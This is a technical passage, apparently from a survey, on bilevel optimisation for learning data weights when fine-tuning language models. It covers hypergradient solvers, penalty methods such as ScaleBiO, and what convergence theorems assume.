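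Putting a factor of one half in front of both losses simplifies the two-source example. It halves every gradient but leaves the fit at $y^* = 5-4w$. At $w=0.5$ the fitted value is 3, so $\nabla_y f = 3-2 = 1$. With $H = 1$ and a mixed derivative of $(y-1)-(y-5) = 4$, the hypergradient is $-4$, half the $-8$ found earlier.

For a model with a billion parameters, $H$ has $10^{18}$ entries, which would fill two million terabytes at two bytes each. $H$ may also have no inverse, because a large network can usually reach the same training loss with many parameter settings, so the loss is flat in some directions. *Select-then-differentiate* (Masiha, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the hypergradient still exists under a condition on the curvature near the minima, provided that exactly one of the equally good models has the lowest upper-level loss. The formula then uses the pseudoinverse of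 $H$, which inverts it in the curved directions and ignores the flat ones.

Their method therefore draws several near-optimal models, keeps the one with the lowest upper-level loss and computes the gradient at that model. The full method required too much computation for language models, so they tested a simplified version that keeps the selection step. With equal fine-tuning budgets, this version scored highest of the methods compared on two mathematics benchmarks, for four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

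### Solving a linear system

The hypergradient does not require $H^{-1}$ itself, only the vector $z = H^{-1}\nabla_y f$, which solves $Hz = \nabla_y f$. One can find it by repeating

$$z \leftarrow z - \beta\,(Hz - \nabla_y f).$$

Automatic differentiation computes the product $Hz$ without forming $H$ by differentiating the number $\langle \nabla_y g, z\rangle$ with respect to $y$. Each product takes a small multiple of the compute needed for an ordinary gradient.

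Starting from $z=0$, the first iteration gives $z = \beta\nabla_y f$. Stopping there reproduces the one-step weight gradient, with $\beta$ as the learning rate. Further iterations correct it, faster in directions where the loss curves more sharply. With $\beta = 1$, one iteration gives the exact value in a direction with curvature 1, but a hundred iterations reach only 63% of the exact value in a direction with curvature 0.01.

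Recent solvers interleave the loops, taking one step on the model, one on $z$ and one on the upper-level variable in each iteration. They still have to store $z$, which is as large as the model, and need working memory for the second derivatives.

### Differentiating through the training steps

Unrolling treats training as one long computation and differentiates through it. If each step is $y_{k+1} = y_k - \eta\nabla_y g(x,y_k)$, the sensitivity $D_k = dy_k/dx$ follows the recursion

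$$D_{k+1} = (I - \eta H)\,D_k - \eta\,\nabla^2_{yx} g.$$

If training in the example starts from the fitted value 3 with $\eta = 0.5$, the sensitivity after one, two, three and four steps is $-2$, $-3$, $-3.5$ and $-3.75$, approaching the exact $-4$. A short unroll therefore underestimates the effect of the weights. This fits the finding of Driss and colleagues that performance dropped sharply when they differentiated through only a few steps at a time.

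Unrolling does not require training to converge, and it measures the effect of the weights on the model that training actually produces. However, it uses a lot of memory, because backpropagation runs the computation in reverse and needs the model as it was at every step. At two bytes per parameter, a seven-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes, so a thousand saved steps take up 14 terabytes. Recomputing some of the steps saves memory but takes more time. One can also carry $D_k$ forward during training, but this takes one model-sized column per upper-level variable, which is feasible for a few source weights but not for 100,000 pair weights.

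### Perturbing the lower level

The penalty method needs only ordinary gradients. *A Fully First-Order Method for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization* (2023) established the first finite-time guarantee for this approach with noisy gradients. It trains a second model, $y_c$, on the lower-level loss plus a small multiple $c$ of the upper-level loss:

$$y_c = \arg\min_y\; g(x,y) + c\,f(x,y).$$

At this model, $\nabla_y g + c\,\nabla_y f = 0$. Differentiating with respect to $c$ at $c=0$ gives $H\,dy_c/dc + \nabla_y f = 0$, so for small $c$

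$$y_c \approx y^* - c\,H^{-1}\nabla_y f.$$

The shift contains the same vector $H^{-1}\nabla_y f$ that the linear system would have to find, but ordinary training has produced it. The shift also changes the lower-level gradient with respect to $x$, by approximately $\nabla^2_{xy} g\,(y_c - y^*)$. Dividing that change by $c$ gives the missing part of the hypergradient:

$$\nabla F(x) \approx \nabla_x f(x,y_c) + \frac{\nabla_x g(x,y_c) - \nabla_x g(x,y^*)}{c}.$$

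The right-hand side is also the exact gradient of the minimum over $y$ of the penalty objective $f + \tfrac1c\,(g - \min_y g)$. The error of the estimate is proportional to $c$.

In the example at $w=0.5$, the perturbed fit is $y_c = (3+2c)/(1+c)$, which is 2.909 when $c = 0.1$. The derivative of the lower-level loss with respect to $w$ is $4y-12$, which is 0 at the original fit and $-0.364$ at the perturbed one. Dividing the difference by $c$ gives an estimate of $-3.64$. For any $c$ the estimate is $-4/(1+c)$, which is $-3.96$ when $c=0.01$.

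Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Faster Gradient Methods for Highly-Smooth Stochastic Bilevel Optimization*, point out that this is a forward difference, the simplest numerical approximation to a derivative. A central difference compares models trained with $+c$ and $-c$. It also takes two training runs, but its error shrinks with $c^2$ if the losses are smooth enough. In the example it gives $-4.04$ at $c=0.1$, about as accurate as the forward difference at $c=0.01$. Training with $-c$ rewards the model for doing badly on the trusted set, so $c$ has to be small enough for the training loss to limit this effect.

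### Why a small $c$ is noisy

Reducing $c$ removes the bias, but the estimate then subtracts two nearly equal numbers and divides by a very small one. In practice, both numbers come from random batches of examples. Suppose the examples in each source of the two-source problem have a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate uses one example from each source. The table shows the result when the two fits are exact.

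| $c$ | Bias | Noise with separate examples for the two fits | Noise with the same examples for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 42 | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 424 | 1.4 |

With separate examples, reducing the noise to the size of the bias takes about 14,000 examples per source at $c=0.1$ and about 115 million at $c=0.01$. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, the batch size similarly grows as $1/(c^2\epsilon^2)$ for a target accuracy $\epsilon$.

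Using the same examples for both fits keeps the noise about the same size as $c$ shrinks, because an example that raises one loss raises the other by nearly the same amount. *On the Complexity of First-Order Methods in Stochastic Bilevel Optimization* (2024) controls the variance this way, assuming that the noisy gradients themselves change smoothly with the model. In reinforcement learning, the two policies would normally generate different responses, so Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, evaluate both on shared trajectories, weighted to correct for the difference between the policies.

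Errors in training the two models also affect the estimate. If each fit in the example is off by an independent error of about 0.01, the estimate at $c = 0.01$ is off by about 5.7, which is more than the gradient itself. Training both models on the same batches reduces this error too, because it makes the errors in the two fits similar.

### Memory for a seven-billion-parameter model

In *BROS*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) count the numbers each technique stores for one transformer block, the repeated unit of a language model. A block with hidden size $n$ has about $12n^2$ parameters. The last column of the table scales their count to a whole model, and the table adds rows to their count for unrolling and for a penalty method that stores two models.

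| Technique | Stored per block | Seven billion parameters, two bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system, exact products $Hz$ | $48n^2$ | 56 GB |
| Linear system, products from gradient differences | $72n^2$ | 84 GB |
| Unrolling 1,000 steps | $12{,}000n^2$ | 14 TB |
| Penalty method, one stored model | $24n^2$ | 28 GB |
| Penalty method, two stored models | $36n^2$ | 42 GB |

The figures leave out the optimiser's running averages, the activations (intermediate outputs that backpropagation reuses) and the extra working memory for second derivatives. The penalty method needs both $y^*$ and $y_c$, so the row with two stored models is more realistic. *BRIDGE* (2026), which applies the method to a text retriever, likewise lists a second set of parameters and optimiser states as the method's overhead.

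Activations take up the same space in the linear-system and penalty methods, which narrows the gap in their memory use. When Zhang, Kong and colleagues trained a 280-million-parameter model, the penalty method used about a quarter less peak memory than the linear-system method. Their own method used about 45% less peak memory than the linear-system method and 27% less than the penalty method. It also solves the linear system, but in a random subspace a quarter of the full width, and it corrects the resulting bias. With their method, the final model's average loss was 2.811, against 2.810 with the full linear system.

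### ScaleBiO's two copies

Developers have scaled the penalty method furthest. *ScaleBiO* (ACL 2025) used it on models with up to 32 billion parameters. The paper lists ten earlier bi-level methods, and the largest model any of them handled was a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, but the list omits Jia's unrolling experiment with an 11-billion-parameter model.

It passes the source weights through a softmax so that they are positive and sum to one. It keeps two copies of the language model and writes the penalty as $\alpha = 1/c$. Each iteration has four steps:

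1. Draw a batch of training examples and a batch of validation examples.
2. Update the plain copy on the weighted training loss.
3. Update the perturbed copy on the validation loss plus $\alpha$ times the weighted training loss.
4. Update the weights, using $\alpha$ times the difference between the two copies' losses on each source.

A source gains weight if its loss is lower under the perturbed copy than under the plain copy, by more than the weighted average reduction across sources. In the two-source example with $c=0.1$, the perturbation lowers the loss on the source with mean 1 from 2 to 1.82 and raises the loss on the other from 2 to 2.19, so the source with mean 1 correctly gains weight.

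Two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model occupy 128 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The usual optimiser, AdamW, would add two running averages for every parameter in both copies, which would take another 256 gigabytes. ScaleBiO avoids most of this extra memory with LISA, which updates only a randomly chosen block of layers at a time, so it stores gradients and running averages only for the current blocks. The experiments ran on eight H100 processors with 80 gigabytes each and took about 6,000 processor-hours.

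The algorithm uses the same training batch for both copies and for the weight update, which limits the noise. However, it picks the block for each copy independently, so at any moment the copies have trained different layers, and part of the difference between them is unrelated to the validation loss.

ScaleBiO's convergence theorem assumes a strongly convex training loss, but a language model's loss is not strongly convex. After $K$ iterations the expected squared hypergradient is at most of order $K^{-2/7}$, so halving the bound takes about 11 times as many iterations. The theorem sets $\alpha = K^{1/7}$, so the $\alpha=100$ used in the large experiments would correspond to $10^{14}$ iterations. Those experiments made three passes over 3,000 examples from each of 18 sources, or about 2,500 iterations if the batches held 64 examples.

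### What the learned weights achieved

Three small tests of ScaleBiO used a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and had known correct outcomes. In the first, 9,000 of the 10,000 training examples had their answers replaced by a full stop, and ScaleBiO gave this source almost no weight. In the second, the validation set was 60% Chinese and 40% English, while the training set was evenly split, and the learned weights came close to 60% and 40%. In the third, ScaleBiO raised the weight of 1,000 answers written by GPT-4 relative to 9,000 answers from a weaker model.

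The larger experiments used 4.2 million supervised examples from 18 sources for conversation and 2.4 million from 10 sources for mathematics. After learning the weights, the developers drew 10,000 or 20,000 examples in proportion to them and fine-tuned a fresh model on the sample. One baseline, LESS, filters examples by their estimated influence on the target task. Another, RHO-LOSS, compares an example's loss under the model in training with its loss under a reference model. SOBA, a bi-level method that solves the linear system, ran out of memory on all three smaller models. The table gives MT-Bench scores and percentage accuracy on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems.

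| Test and model | Equal weights | LESS | RHO-LOSS | ScaleBiO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, Llama 3 8B | 6.11 | 6.06 | 6.89 | 7.12 |
| MT-Bench, Qwen2 7B | 6.66 | 7.18 | 7.34 | 7.76 |
| MT-Bench, Gemma 2 9B | 5.31 | 7.20 | 7.38 | 7.51 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 53.6 | 52.5 | 53.8 | 56.2 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2 7B | 65.0 | 71.6 | 70.7 | 74.1 |
| GSM8K, Gemma 2 9B | 56.3 | 57.9 | 56.9 | 59.4 |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 14.2 | 14.0 | 13.6 | 15.1 |
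| MATH, Qwen2 7B | 36.7 | 38.9 | 38.8 | 41.7 |
| MATH, Gemma 2 9B | 24.8 | 28.3 | 25.0 | 30.0 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 32B | 78.1 | out of memory | out of memory | 87.1 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5 32B | 54.0 | out of memory | out of memory | 59.8 |

ScaleBiO scored highest in every comparison. On the mathematics tests with the smaller models, it beat the best baseline by 0.9 to 2.8 points. The baselines could also train on the validation examples, so extra data do not explain its lead. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the only baseline was equal weighting.

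On the mathematics task, the three largest of the ten weights learned for Qwen2 added up to 36%, compared with 30% under equal weighting, and none of the others exceeded 10.2%. The learned mixture was close to an equal one, yet it scored nine points higher on GSM8K. Differences between training runs may account for part of that gain, but the table gives only one score per setting, with no spread.

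On the conversation task, 94.5% of the learned weight went to one source for Qwen2, and 98.6% went to another for a 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. For Gemma 2, the largest weights went to Portuguese, Korean and Italian translations of an instruction dataset, which the developers had included as irrelevant sources. The developers suggest that each model family needs different data because of its pretraining. The weights may also partly reflect noise, since different mixtures can lead to similar scores. However, weights learned on the eight-billion-parameter Llama carried over to the 70-billion version, raising its MT-Bench score from 7.85 to 8.05.

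For the conversation task, GPT-4 was prompted with questions from MT-Bench and wrote 1,200 trusted examples in the style of that benchmark. The trusted set therefore matched the test much more closely than a developer could usually arrange.

Another test used harder competition problems and a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With a single attempt per question, ScaleBiO solved one more question than the best baseline on one set of 30 and two more on another. The lead disappeared when the model's answer was the majority vote over 64 attempts.

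All these experiments weight supervised data and use the ordinary language-modelling loss at both levels. None uses preference pairs. The algorithm needs only gradients, so it would also work with a DPO loss, and DORM uses a similar solver to weight preference datasets. But the gains at 32 billion parameters are evidence only for weighting demonstrations.

### Keeping the copies together

The copies in a penalty method can drift apart for reasons unrelated to the validation set. *TANDEM* (2026) deals with this by training one copy throughout and restarting the other from it before each weight update. Both then train for a set number of steps, one on the training data alone and the other on the validation data as well. Because of the restart, the copies may not have time to separate fully. In the two-source example, with $c=0.1$, a learning rate of 0.5 and the first copy already at its optimum,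 one step gives a gradient estimate of $-2.0$ and three steps give $-3.3$, compared with $-3.64$ after full training.

*TANDEM* also gives an argument for when weighting matters. If each source has the same loss on training and validation data, and the validation loss sums the sources equally, then equal weights are a solution. The training and validation losses roughly match when data are abundant and the model sees each example once. With few examples, or repeated passes over them, the model overfits some sources more than others, and unequal weights can help. The argument depends on the validation set weighting all sources equally. When the validation set has a different mixture, as in ScaleBiO's test with Chinese and English, unequal weights can be best however much data there is.

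### LeGo-BiO needs only the trained model

LeGo-BiO, the method in *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (November 2026), treats fine-tuning as a black box that takes data weights and returns trained parameters, and does not need the training loss or its gradients. It does need the trained parameters and the gradient of the validation loss, so a fine-tuning service that returned only the model's responses would not be enough.

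Let $\bar y(x)$ be the model that the black box returns for weights $x$. For each weight $j$, LeGo-BiO starts from the previous weights $x^{\text{old}}$ and changes only that one to its current value, which gives a point $\tilde x_j$. If $s_j$ is the old value minus the current one, the estimate is

$$[\nabla F]_j \approx \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} + \Big\langle \frac{\bar y(x^{\text{old}}) - \bar y(\tilde x_j)}{s_j},\; \nabla_y f \Big\rangle,$$

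with both derivatives of $f$ taken at $\tilde x_j$ and its returned model. Suppose the previous weight in the two-source example was 0.4 and the current one is 0.5. The fits are 3.4 and 3, so the quotient is $0.4/(-0.1) = -4$. The validation gradient at 3 is 1, and the estimate is $-4$. It is exact here because the fit changes linearly with the weight. Changing all the weights at once would show only their combined effect on the model, which is why the method changes one at a time.

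With exact gradients, the average squared hypergradient after $T$ sweeps through the weights is of order $1/T$, and with noisy ones it is of order $1/\sqrt{T}$. Both rates require the error in the models returned by the black box to shrink geometrically. With $d$ weights and an error that stays at a fixed size $\delta$, the method only reaches a region where the squared hypergradient is of order $d\,\delta^2$. The proof replaces strong convexity with a weaker PL-type condition, but still assumes that each setting of the weights has a single best model.

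It also assumes that the returned model varies smoothly with the weights. Two fine-tuning runs with different random batches end at different parameters even when the weights are identical, and dividing by a small $s_j$ magnifies that difference. The assumption is reasonable for runs that use the same batches and starting point.

Each sweep requires training $d+1$ models. With 18 sources, 100 sweeps would take 1,900 fine-tuning runs, and with one weight for each of 100,000 preference pairs, a single sweep would take 100,001. To reduce the computation, the developers suggest training the models in parallel, updating a random subset of the weights at a time, or expressing the weights through a few parameters. The penalty method needs two models however many weights there are.

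The alignment test on Llama 3.2 1B had only two groups, the preferred and the rejected responses from Anthropic-HH. Both levels used the ordinary language-modelling loss, so the preference labels were used only to sort responses into these groups. LeGo-BiO reached a training loss similar to that of three methods with full access to the lower level, and converged much faster than two of them.

The comparison measures the loss, not the quality of the model's responses. With two groups and a softmax, the only number to learn is the share of the preferred responses. The three fine-tuning runs in each sweep could instead test three values of that share directly, and a few sweeps' worth of runs would cover the range. The experiment does not include that baseline.

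## What a convergence guarantee says and assumes

Most of the solvers described so far have a convergence theorem, and nearly all of these theorems bound the size of the hypergradient at the weights or reward the solver returns. The theorems differ mainly in what they assume about the lower level. Without some such assumption, the hypergradient may not exist.

### Points with a small hypergradient

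A point $x$ is an $\epsilon$-stationary point of the hyper-objective $F$ if $\|\nabla F(x)\| \le \epsilon$. Theorists aim for such a point rather than a global minimum because hyper-objectives are rarely convex, and no efficient method can guarantee finding the global minimum of a general nonconvex function.

Plain gradient descent shows where the rates come from. Suppose the gradient of $F$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and each step subtracts $1/L$ times the gradient. Every step then lowers $F$ by at least $\|\nabla F\|^2/(2L)$. If $F$ starts at most $\Delta$ above its lowest value, the average squared gradient over $T$ steps is at most $2L\Delta/T$, so bringing it down to $\epsilon^2$ takes $2L\Delta/\epsilon^2$ steps. With $L=\Delta=1$, that is 200 steps for $\epsilon=0.1$ and 20,000 for $\epsilon=0.01$. When the gradients are noisy, gradient descent needs on the order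 of $\epsilon^{-4}$ samples, and no method can improve on that order without further assumptions.

Guarantees for noisy problems bound averages. Pan and Yang (2026), in *Optimal Stochastic Bilevel Optimization with First-Order Oracles*, pick one iterate $x_R$ uniformly at random and prove that $\mathbb{E}\|\nabla F(x_R)\|^2 \le \epsilon^2$. By Markov's inequality, the gradient norm at $x_R$ exceeds $3\epsilon$ with probability at most 1/9. The bound does not cover the last iterate, which most developers would keep.

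### Why published rates are hard to compare

Some papers use $\epsilon$ to bound the gradient norm and others to bound its square. Pan and Yang bound the norm, while Gaur and colleagues bound the square, so the $\epsilon^{-2}$ samples in their theorem correspond to $\epsilon^{-4}$ in Pan and Yang's convention. For a gradient norm of 0.1, the theorem's bound is a constant times 10,000 samples, not a constant times 100.

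Papers also state their bounds in different units. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* counts sweeps through the weights, and its rates amount to $\epsilon^{-2}$ sweeps with exact gradients and $\epsilon^{-4}$ with noisy ones. These are the same orders as for gradient descent, but each sweep takes many fine-tuning runs. ScaleBiO's bound amounts to $\epsilon^{-7}$ iterations. In reinforcement learning, a sample can be a trajectory or a single step, which for a language model means a response or a token.

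The rest of this section uses $\epsilon$ for the norm and counts gradient samples unless it states otherwise.

### What the guarantee leaves out

A stationary point may not be a good solution. In the two-source example, with the factor of one half in both losses, the hypergradient is $-4(3-4w)$, which is zero only at the best weight, 0.75. But ScaleBiO and similar solvers pass the weights through a softmax, which multiplies this hypergradient by $w(1-w)$. At $w=0.005$ the product is $-0.06$, so a solver that had put 99.5% of the weight on the source with mean 5 would count as having converged at $\epsilon=0.1$. Its upper-level loss would be 4.4, while the lowest possible loss is 0.

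The guarantee also does not extend from a small trusted set to the preferences that the set is meant to represent. In the earlier example, where the trusted average is 3 and the true mean is 2, the solver finds a hypergradient of exactly zero at $w=0.5$, but the hypergradient for the true mean there is $-4$. Theorems that count samples assume that each sample is a fresh draw, so covering people's preferences at large would require a new trusted example for every upper-level sample. Even if the constant in the $\epsilon^{-4}$ rate were 1, reaching $\epsilon = 0.1$ would take 10,000 examples, and the trusted sets described earlier hold between about 250 and 10,000. Developers reuse these examples many times, so the theorem applies only to the average loss on the set.

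The upper-level loss measures agreement with recorded labels. If labellers favour long answers over correct ones, even the global minimum of the hyper-objective reproduces that preference.

### A strongly convex lower level

Suppose the lower-level loss curves upwards by at least $\mu$ in every direction, and its gradient with respect to $y$ changes by at most $\ell$ per unit change in $x$. Then each $x$ has exactly one solution $y^*(x)$, and moving $x$ by a distance $d$ moves the solution by at most $\ell d/\mu$. In the two-source example, $\mu=1$ and $\ell=4$, and the fit does move by 4 per unit of $w$. With a few further smoothness conditions, the gradient of the hyper-objective also changes at a bounded rate, so the argument for gradient descent applies to it too.

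Gu, Wu and Yang (2026) review the history of the rates under this assumption. By 2021, a method called stocBiO needed $\epsilon^{-4}$ noisy samples, the same order as a problem with one level, but it relied on products with second derivatives. The penalty method needs only gradients, but its first theorem, in 2023, gave higher counts of $\epsilon^{-3}$ with exact gradients and $\epsilon^{-7}$ with noisy ones. Later analyses lowered these to $\epsilon^{-2}$ and $\epsilon^{-6}$.

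The extra factor of $\epsilon^{-2}$ in the noisy case comes from estimating second derivatives by subtracting noisy gradients. Pan and Yang's method takes such differences at a spacing $\tau$. If the lower-level gradients are smooth to order $p$, the bias is of order $\tau^p$, so a bias of $\epsilon$ allows a spacing of $\epsilon^{1/p}$. The variance of a single sample is of order $1/\tau^2$, and reducing it to $\epsilon^2$ takes a batch of order

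$$\frac{1}{\tau^2\epsilon^2} = \epsilon^{-2-2/p}.$$

With $\epsilon^{-2}$ gradient steps, the total is $\epsilon^{-4-2/p}$ samples. This rough count matches the rate that Pan and Yang prove for a more efficient algorithm that updates everything at once. The standard assumptions correspond to $p=1$ and give $\epsilon^{-6}$. With $p=2$ the rate is $\epsilon^{-5}$, and it approaches $\epsilon^{-4}$ as $p$ grows. Halving $\epsilon$ therefore multiplies the number of samples by 64 when $p=1$ and by 32 when $p=2$. Networks with smooth activations have derivatives of every order, but the bounds on those derivatives affect the constants that these rates leave out.

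Pan and Yang also prove that, for any fixed $p$, no method can beat this rate. The table compares the best known methods with the proven lower bound, leaving out logarithmic factors. The condition number $\kappa$ is roughly the ratio of the sharpest to the flattest curvature of the lower-level loss.

| Information available | Best known method | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients | $\kappa^{3.5}\epsilon^{-2}$ | $\kappa^{2.5}\epsilon^{-2}$ |
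| Noisy gradients and products with second derivatives | $\kappa^{6}\epsilon^{-4}$ | $\epsilon^{-4}$ |
| Noisy gradients only | $\kappa^{11}\epsilon^{-6}$ | $\kappa^{8}\epsilon^{-6}$ |
| Noisy gradients only, smooth to order $p$ | $\epsilon^{-4-2/p}$ | $\epsilon^{-4-2/p}$ |

The results for the methods use a larger version of $\kappa$ that also includes other smoothness constants, so the gaps in $\kappa$ are only approximate. The minimum in the third row comes from Gu and colleagues. Less than a year earlier, Ji (2025) proved a minimum of only $\kappa^{5/2}\epsilon^{-4}$ for noisy gradients in *Lower Complexity Bounds for Nonconvex-Strongly-Convex Bilevel Optimization with First-Order Oracles*.

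Gu and colleagues construct a function in which an algorithm can discover the useful coordinates only one at a time, in a fixed order. There are on the order of $\kappa^2/\epsilon^2$ such coordinates. A noisy gradient reveals the next one so rarely that finding it takes on the order of $\kappa^6/\epsilon^4$ queries. The bound is the product of these two quantities.

The dependence on $\kappa$ can matter more than the dependence on $\epsilon$. If the curvature ranges from 0.01 to 1, then $\kappa=100$ and $\kappa^8=10^{16}$. The bound is for the worst problem in the class, so a particular training run may be far easier. But the matching guarantee is equally pessimistic, so it doesn't usefully estimate how long a real run will take.

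The minimum of $\epsilon^{-6}$ also assumes a fresh random sample for every gradient, so it does not cover methods such as ScaleBiO, which use the same batch for both copies of a model. Gaur and colleagues reach the equivalent of $\epsilon^{-4}$ in a reinforcement learning problem, partly by sharing samples.

### Many equally good models

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition is weaker than strong convexity. It requires that, for some $\mu>0$,

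$$\|\nabla_y g(x,y)\|^2 \ge 2\mu\,\big(g(x,y) - \min_{y'} g(x,y')\big).$$

A point with zero gradient must then be a global minimum. Gradient descent converges quickly, because each step of size $1/L$ multiplies the gap between the current loss and the lowest loss by at most $1-\mu/L$. The loss need not be convex, and it may have many minima.

With many minima, the hyper-objective needs a rule for choosing among them. Chen, Xu and Zhang (2023), in *On Finding Small Hyper-Gradients in Bilevel Optimization*, use the most favourable one:

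$$F(x) = \min_{y \in Y^*(x)} f(x,y),$$

where $Y^*(x)$ is the set of lower-level solutions. Training may end at a different one. Let the lower-level loss be $\tfrac12(y_1+y_2-x)^2$, which satisfies the PL condition with $\mu=2$, and let the upper-level loss be $\tfrac12(y_1-1)^2$. For every $x$, some solution has $y_1=1$, so $F$ is zero everywhere and every $x$ is optimal. But gradient descent from $(0,0)$ ends at $y_1=y_2=x/2$, where the upper-level loss is $\tfrac12(x/2-1)^2$. At $x=0$ that loss is 0.5, and it reaches zero only at $x=2$.

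$F$ can lack a derivative at some points even when we choose the lower-level solution that minimises the upper-level loss. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the lower-level loss is $\tfrac12y_2^2$, the upper-level loss is $xy_1$, and both components of $y$ lie between 0 and 1. The lower-level solutions have $y_2=0$ and any allowed value of $y_1$. Choosing the $y_1$ that minimises $xy_1$ gives $F(x)=\min(x,0)$, which has a kink at zero.

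To rule this out, they require the combined loss $g+cf$ to satisfy the PL condition with the same $\mu$ for every small $c\ge0$. This uniform condition is much stronger than it looks. Take two lower-level solutions $y$ and $y'$, with $y'$ having the lower upper-level loss. At $y$ the gradient of $g$ is zero, so the squared gradient of the combined loss is $c^2\|\nabla_y f\|^2$. The combined loss at $y$ is at least $c\,(f(x,y)-f(x,y'))$ above its minimum. The uniform condition therefore implies

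$$c\,\|\nabla_y f(x,y)\|^2 \ge 2\mu\,\big(f(x,y)-f(x,y')\big).$$

As $c$ shrinks to zero, the left side vanishes, so the two upper-level losses must be equal. The theory thus allows many lower-level solutions only if they all have the same loss on the trusted set.

Under this condition, Chen and colleagues show that a simple penalty method needs $\epsilon^{-2}$ exact gradients, up to logarithmic factors. It needs $\epsilon^{-4}$ if only the upper-level gradients are noisy, and $\epsilon^{-6}$ if the gradients at both levels are noisy. These orders match those under strong convexity because the proof works in the directions where the lower-level loss curves.

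### Responses that jump

Without either condition, a tiny change in $x$ can move the lower-level solution a long way. Chen and colleagues cite an example from 1987 in which the lower level minimises $xy$ over $0\le y\le1$ and the upper-level loss is $x^2+y^2$. The solution is $y=0$ for positive $x$ and $y=1$ for negative $x$, so the hyper-objective drops from about 1 to about 0 as $x$ increases through zero. At $x=-0.01$ the hypergradient is only $-0.02$, so the point counts as stationary for $\epsilon=0.05$, although moving to $x=0.01$ would remove almost all the loss.

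The same thing happens in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Let $y$ be the probability that a policy writes response B, and let $x$ be the reward of response A minus that of B. The policy that minimises $xy$ switches from always writing B to always writing A as $x$ passes zero. A KL penalty of strength $\beta$ towards an even split changes the solution to $y=\sigma(-x/\beta)$, whose steepest slope is $1/(4\beta)$ in magnitude. This is 2.5 for $\beta=0.1$ and 25 for $\beta=0.01$. The penalty makes this lower level strongly convex, but the strong convexity constant shrinks towards zero with $\beta$.

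Chen and colleagues also prove that ordinary convexity is not enough, even when the hyper-objective is perfectly smooth. For any budget of $T$ upper-level steps with $K$ lower-level steps each, they construct a lower-level problem with $q=2TK$ variables:

$$g(y)=\tfrac18\big(y_1-1/\sqrt q\big)^2+\tfrac18\sum_{j=1}^{q-1}(y_{j+1}-y_j)^2.$$

At the solution, every variable equals $1/\sqrt q$. When the variables start at zero, the first gradient step changes only $y_1$, the second also changes $y_2$, and so on down the chain. The upper-level loss depends only on variables in the second half, which the budget is too small to reach. The algorithm therefore computes an upper-level gradient of zero at every step and stays at its starting point, $x=0$. The hyper-objective is $(x+1)^2/2$, so its true gradient there is 1.

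The result covers algorithms that change a variable only after some earlier gradient for it was nonzero, which includes the standard bi-level methods. The lower-level loss at the starting point is $1/(8q)$ above its minimum, or about 0.00006 with 2,000 variables. A model's training loss can therefore be very close to its minimum while its hypergradient is completely wrong.

### Which condition a language model meets

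The KL-penalised objective is strongly convex over probability distributions, which is why the closed form gives a single policy, but not over the parameters of the language model that represents the policy. Swapping two hidden units together with their weights changes the parameters but not the outputs, so the best parameters are not unique.

A lower level that trains on preference pairs may have no solution. The DPO loss on a labelled pair falls as the reward gap grows but never reaches zero. If a network can order every pair as labelled and keep widening the gaps, no parameter setting minimises the loss. Weight decay or early stopping gives the lower level a definite result, but the hyper-objective then depends on the decay strength or stopping point as well as on the data weights.

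PL is more plausible, and Chen and colleagues cite several analyses of neural network training that use it. But Gaur and colleagues give a counterexample to show that it does not follow from having a smooth policy and an exact value function. Their problem has a single state and two actions, with rewards 1 and 0. A parameter $\theta$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ sets the probability of the better action to

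$$\pi_\theta(1)=\tfrac12+\tfrac14\sin\theta.$$

Both actions always have a probability of at least one quarter, and a table with two entries represents the action values exactly. The normalised return is also $\tfrac12+\tfrac14\sin\theta$, which reaches its maximum of $\tfrac34$ at $\theta=\pi/2$. The gradient is zero at $\theta=-\pi/2$ as well, but the return there is only $\tfrac14$, which is $\tfrac12$ below the maximum. The PL condition requires the squared gradient norm to be at least a positive multiple of this shortfall, so it fails for every $\mu>0$.

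This example alone would be a weak objection, because the bad point is the worst policy in the family and any small disturbance moves gradient ascent away from it. Gaur and colleagues therefore add one that traps the algorithm. The probability of the better action is now

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac16\big(\cos\theta+\tfrac12\cos2\theta\big),$$

and the objective includes a KL penalty towards an even split. At $\theta=\pi$ the policy chooses the better action 42% of the time, and this is a strict local optimum for every positive penalty strength. If the better action has a reward of 1 and $\beta=1$, the best policy in the family chooses it 73% of the time, but gradient steps that start near $\theta=\pi$ lead back to 42%. The KL penalty makes the problem well behaved over distributions, and the parameterisation undoes that.

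Multilayer networks have a problem similar to the one in the sine example. With a smooth activation that is zero at zero, such as tanh, setting all the hidden weights of a deep network to zero makes the gradient zero for every weight. PL therefore fails on any region that contains this point and a point with lower loss. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, far from that point, so the example does not show that PL fails where fine-tuning takes place.

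Gaur and colleagues also prove that no bounded objective can satisfy PL over the whole parameter space unless it is constant, because under PL, following the gradient uphill would make the objective grow exponentially and exceed any bound. The result applies to a policy objective when the rewards and network outputs are bounded, but not to the supervised loss, which can grow without limit. PL can still hold on a limited region, though its constant may be tiny. For the function $\tanh^2(a)$, the constant is about 0.35 when $a$ stays between $-1$ and $1$, and about 0.0002 when it stays between $-3$ and $3$. Since the rates under PL grow with $\kappa^4$ to $\kappa^{12}$, such a drop can make a guarantee useless in practice.

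The uniform version of PL is even harder to defend for data weighting. It requires all equally well-trained models to have the same loss on the trusted set, but large networks can usually fit their training data in many ways that differ on other examples. If a model can minimise the training loss on every example at once, any positive weights give the same set of solutions, and the hyper-objective doesn't depend on the weights. Any effect of the weights then comes from where training starts and when it stops, which the theory leaves out.

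A more realistic alternative is to assume good behaviour only near the starting model and prove that training stays there. Gaur and colleagues do this, and their guarantee concerns the best policy in that neighbourhood.

### Lower levels with constraints

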